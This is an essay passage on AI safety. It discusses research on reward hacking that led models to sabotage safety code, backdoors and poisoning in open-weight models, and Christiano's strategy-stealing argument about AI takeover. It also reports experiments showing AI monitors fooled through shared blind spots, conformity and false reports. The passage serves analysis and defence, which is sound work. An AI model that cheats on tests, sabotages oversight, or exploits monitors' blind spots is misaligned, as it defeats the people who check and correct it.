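Attackers or experimenters planted all of these behaviours deliberately. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) shows that similar behaviour can develop without anyone planting it. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can fail. The researchers gave a model documents about such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks where the tricks worked.

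The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code for safety research. This resembles the emergent misalignment that followed fine-tuning on insecure code.

After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A company that tested it only in conversation would have thought the training had fully worked. But the "trigger" was just a type of work, so the company could have found the problem by testing the model on that work. Safety training on a wider range of tasks worked, and so did preventing the cheating. A third remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but this no longer led to the wider misbehaviour.

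### What access to weights and data changes

A customer with hosted access can test a model with prompts and inspect its actions, but has to trust the developer to scan and retrain the weights. The developer of a closed model can do both, and also has the training data. Publishing the weights lets outsiders scan and retrain them too, and check the developer's work.

Published training data would help most when combined with a scanner. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens to find 250 bad documents, and an automatic filter may miss the poison that Hu and colleagues found most effective, because it reads like ordinary technical writing. But if a scanner finds ten possible triggers, a defender can search the data for each one and read the text that follows it. This would reveal what the backdoor does, which the defender needs to know to write corrective examples. Few defenders can do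 this today, because developers of open-weight models rarely publish their training data.

Publishing training data also protects only against outsiders who poison an honest developer's data. Someone who deliberately publishes a tampered model can leave the poisoned examples out of the published dataset. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises one popular model can reach everyone who builds on it. Almost anyone could fine-tune a well-known model to add both a useful skill and a backdoor, then upload the result.

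Closed models are also exposed to poisoned web text, and their customers cannot check for it. But a stranger cannot offer those customers an altered copy of the model. Open weights make scanning possible, but much of that scanning is needed because open weights also make tampering easy.

A defender can avoid most of that danger by downloading models only from their original developers and checking that each file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, matches the one the developer published. A company that needs a model with a special skill can then do the fine-tuning itself, on data it has checked. Having the weights is probably a net advantage for a security team with the staff to do this. A hospital with two technicians would be better off using a hosted model than a stranger's improved version of an open one, however well that version scores on tests.

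## Whether many separately trained AI systems protect against a misaligned one

Even if nobody can be sure that a model has no hidden faults, a defender can have other AI systems watch it. A hospital might let one model manage its network and have a model from a different developer check each change. On a larger scale, if many people have capable, well-behaved AI systems, those systems might notice one that goes wrong, shut it out of their networks and outcompete it for money and computing power. Altman expressed an early version of this idea in 2015, when he hoped that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor.

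### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gives the most careful version of this argument. Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99% with the help of AI systems that do what they want. We can divide the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the misaligned AI, each should end up with about as much influence as it does, so people keep roughly 99% of the influence over the future.

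Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. If the AI gets rich by designing better chips, an aligned AI can design chips too and pay the profits to its owners. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians prove that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it. Christiano has no such proof for AI, and he treats the assumption as a plausible default while looking for ways it could fail.

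The result is sensitive to small differences in how fast each side grows. If the misaligned AI starts with a share s and multiplies its resources by a each year, while everyone else multiplies theirs by b, its share after t years is:

s·aᵗ / (s·aᵗ + (1 − s)·bᵗ)

| Years | Misaligned AI's share if everyone's resources double yearly | Its share if other people's grow by only 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
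| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 4% |
| 10 | 1% | 15% |
| 16 | 1% | 50% |
| 20 | 1% | 76% |

People might grow their resources more slowly because they stop to check what their AI systems are doing. In this example they would have years to notice the problem and respond, but if the same growth happened every month, they would have sixteen months before the misaligned AI had half of all resources.

Even if the assumption holds, an AI with 1% of the world's resources could still do harm, for example by shutting down many hospitals. The assumption also doesn't require broad access, because a single company with well-aligned systems and the other 99% of resources could do the copying just as well.

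### When copying doesn't work

The most important exception on Christiano's list is that alignment may be hard. If developers can build powerful systems but can't make them do what people want, people have no aligned system with which to copy the strategy. If developers can build aligned systems, but only slower or weaker ones, the right-hand column of the table applies.

People are also easier to kill than software. A misaligned AI could threaten to release a virus that would not affect it, but an aligned AI would gain nothing by making the same threat, because the virus would kill the people on its own side. A misaligned AI may take risks that few people would want their own AI to match, such as a plan with a 90% chance of getting it destroyed. It could persuade people to hand over their money, and may be much harder to persuade than they are.

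Finally, some people will choose not to compete. Someone who leaves their savings in a bank account and refuses to use AI will fall behind an AI that invests everything. Broad access helps most with this exception, because people who can't afford a capable model, or whose government has banned it, can't compete even if they want to.

### Copies of the same model

Whether other systems can contain a misaligned one depends on how alike they are. Suppose there are 100 AI systems and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, about ten will be misaligned and the other 90 can contain them. If all 100 instead come from one ancestor, and any misalignment comes from it too, there is a 90% chance that all are aligned and a 10% chance that all are misaligned. The average number of misaligned systems is still ten, but there is now a 10% chance that no aligned systems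 are left to contain them.

Many apparently separate systems share an ancestor. Xu and colleagues cite Hugging Face's August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Constellation Research reported that developers were adding about 180 to 210 a day. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's own count was over 300,000. A Hugging Face table of 134,553 Qwen derivatives lists 70% as adapters, the small sets of extra weights that LoRA and similar methods produce.

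These counts slightly overstate the problem. Qwen is a large family, the derivatives in that table start from 271 base models, and many of those derivatives probably have hardly any users. But the pattern goes beyond Qwen. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 models, 90.1% of those it examined, back to 161 originals.

Models derived from another model can inherit its flaws. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to trick a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed on unrelated models. Someone who learns to fool one Qwen model may therefore be able to fool thousands of related models. Defenders can also use information about ancestry. *LLM DNA* (2025) suggests that when auditors find a fault in a model, they should check its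 descendants first. But developers who upload a model to Hugging Face don't have to report its ancestry, and nobody verifies what they do report.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap is probably harmless, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and good models will also agree wherever the answer key is mistaken. But when one model graded another, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would have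 given itself. A model that checks another's work could miss sabotage for the same reason.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimate how many independent forecasters a group of N similar ones is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten copies of a small Llama model, betting on which of two answers was true, had a correlation of about 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were hardly any better. Between different model families the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten models equivalent to about 2.2. Much of the similarity came from preference training, which raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models from Ai2. This is a difficulty for defenders because developers use the same kind of training to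 make models behave well.

The same may be true of larger models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, even perfect forecasters would all be wrong in the same direction whenever something unlikely happened, so this measure overstates how similar the models are.

Shared blind spots limit how much extra checkers help. Suppose a checker misses 20% of attempts to sabotage a program. Ten independent checkers would all miss an attempt about once in ten million. But if half of those misses come from a blind spot that every checker has, 10% of the sabotage will get through however many checkers there are. A defender should therefore choose a checker whose ancestry differs from that of the model it checks. Open weights from several developers make this easier, although two hosted models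 from different companies might do just as well.

### Whether AI systems catch one another

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether AI agents could police each other. They simulated three settings in which agents compete: marketing products on social media, running rival chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. In one version, half the agents had been fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, which made them misaligned more generally. Every agent knew the rules and could report others for breaking them. At first, a single report was enough to remove the accused agent.

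In the marketing and chatbot settings, the misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of their competitors, although nobody had trained them to. Good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because an agent that takes too many fish harms all the others, including misaligned ones.

Ye and Steinhardt then had a small AI model check the reports, and gave each agent a reputation based on the results:

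reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Each agent has a reputation score based on how many accurate and false reports it has made, and a parameter k sets the size of the penalty for false ones. New agents start at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report lowers the score to 1/3, and three lower it to about 0.10. The system checks an accusation immediately if the accuser has a good reputation, but an accuser with a bad reputation needs other agents to support the claim. The best of these systems removed bad agents as successfully as the original rule while wrongly removing half as many good ones.

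This is encouraging for a platform that can check reports and remove agents, but nobody has that power over a model that a criminal runs on private computers. The good and bad agents were also versions of the same model, so neither side was more capable.

The number of honest systems also matters. Begin and colleagues had ten agents debate questions with two possible answers. With nine honest agents and one instructed to mislead the others, the group was right 74% of the time, slightly better than the 70% an agent achieved alone. With two honest agents and eight misleading ones, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. This fits Christiano's condition that aligned systems must start with most of the resources.

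Even a minority of attackers can sway a group that values agreement. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had 12 copies of a small Llama model act as monitors, deciding whether to dismiss a security alert or pass it to a human. Each monitor remembered its last five encounters with other monitors, including their decisions. The researchers then replaced some monitors with attackers that always chose to dismiss. The honest monitors dismissed a borderline alert 61% of the time when there were two attackers and 68% when there were five. On a similar alert, an attack raised dismissals by 21 percentage points when the monitors could see only one another's decisions, but had almost no effect when they could also see the honest monitors' reasons. Seeing reasons did not always protect the group, though. After the attackers had gone, the honest monitors' average behaviour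 returned roughly to its earlier level.

In experiments by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, some groups never recovered. Agents repeatedly chose between two opinions, A and B, after seeing what everyone else thought. Across nine models, the chance that an agent chose A was close to:

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

The group's opinion m runs from −1, when everyone backs B, to 1, when everyone backs A. The agent's leaning towards A is h, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 60% of the time. If 90% of the group backs B, it chooses A only 6% of the time, so the majority for B persists even though every agent leans towards A. In one case, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50. The group switched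 sides and did not switch back after the 35 had left.

Neither experiment shows AI defenders giving in to something clearly harmful. Magistrali and Shani's instructions rewarded the monitors for agreeing, and De Marzo and colleagues tested matters of opinion. Still, it would be sensible for AI monitors to judge a suspicious action before they learn what the others decided.

### A separate agent for each person

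If everyone has their own AI agent, the agents will often have to share things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios with four kinds of shared resource. The scenarios involved researchers dividing a computing budget, programmers trying to get their code merged before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placing a food order or booking a trip together. In each scenario, either one agent coordinated for everybody, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

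| Setting and measure | Claude Opus 5: one coordinator, then separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5: one coordinator, then separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget (share of the best possible result) | 64%, then 30% | 32%, then 12% |
| Merging code (share of the best possible result) | 92%, then 81% | 93%, then 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 84%, then 71% | 74%, then 65% |

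In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator respected one person's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

These agents ran into trouble even though nobody had made them misaligned, partly because many of them did nothing. When teams of Sonnet 5 agents sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the proportion that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back others' jobs without asking. If agents also fail to act when guarding against a misaligned system, a thousand of them might notice it and each leave the response to the rest.

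Simple changes often closed the gap. Teams of four and eight Claude agents did better than the coordinator when they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value. Firmer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success at the clinic from 71% to 95%. But agents set up separately by strangers may have no leader or common instructions. Paliskara and colleagues did not test whether a team could resist a misaligned member. A single coordinator would be worse than a team if the coordinator itself were misaligned.

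### More developers, more chances of a mistake

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what happens when any one of several well-meaning people can act on behalf of everyone. Suppose 20 developers each have a similar model, and publishing its weights would do more harm than good. Each developer judges the matter honestly but has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. With N developers and a chance p of error, the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

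1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For 20 developers that is 64%, compared with 5% for one. The most optimistic developer in effect decides for all of them.

One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could take them back, as with published model weights.

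The 64% figure depends on developers making mistakes independently. If they rely on the same safety tests, they will more often be right or wrong together, which makes a lone mistaken release less likely. The calculation also leaves out profit and rivalry, which could push developers to publish even when they have doubts.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should take a vote, defer to laws and institutions, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for the problem largely avoid it. Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. If 20 officials could each block a release, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly opposing a good one, at least one of them would block a good release 64% of the time.

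Acting alone has also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. That defence works better for leaks and scientific ideas than for something like a pandemic virus, where one bad decision could cancel out the benefits of many good ones.

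### One system with nothing to check it

The same arithmetic shows the danger of leaving AI to a single developer. Suppose that each developer has an independent 5% chance of training a misaligned system without noticing, and that all the systems have equal resources.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one system is misaligned | Chance that more than half are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
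| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 64% | Less than one in a billion |

With one developer, there is a 5% chance that the only powerful AI in the world is misaligned and nothing can oppose it. With 20, at least one system will probably be misaligned, but aligned systems will almost certainly outnumber the misaligned ones. Having more developers increases the danger from anything one system could do alone, such as releasing a virus, but reduces the danger of a system slowly taking over the economy, because it would have to beat the others. The slow takeover is closer to what Christiano had in mind.

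Bostrom and colleagues notice a similar weakness in letting one member of a group decide for everyone. This would avoid the unilateralist's curse, but nobody would correct that person's errors or biases. A company with a monopoly on AI would have no careless rivals, but outsiders would have no comparable system to find the company's mistakes.

The right-hand column is too optimistic if developers' failures have a common cause, such as a training method that they all use. It still suggests that the first few independent developers provide most of the protection. But few organisations can pre-train a leading model, and letting more people download and fine-tune existing weights barely increases the number of independent systems, so 150,000 Qwen derivatives provide far less protection than 150,000 separately trained models would. Downloadable weights do let people outside the big companies use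 one developer's model to check another's, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the July break-in.
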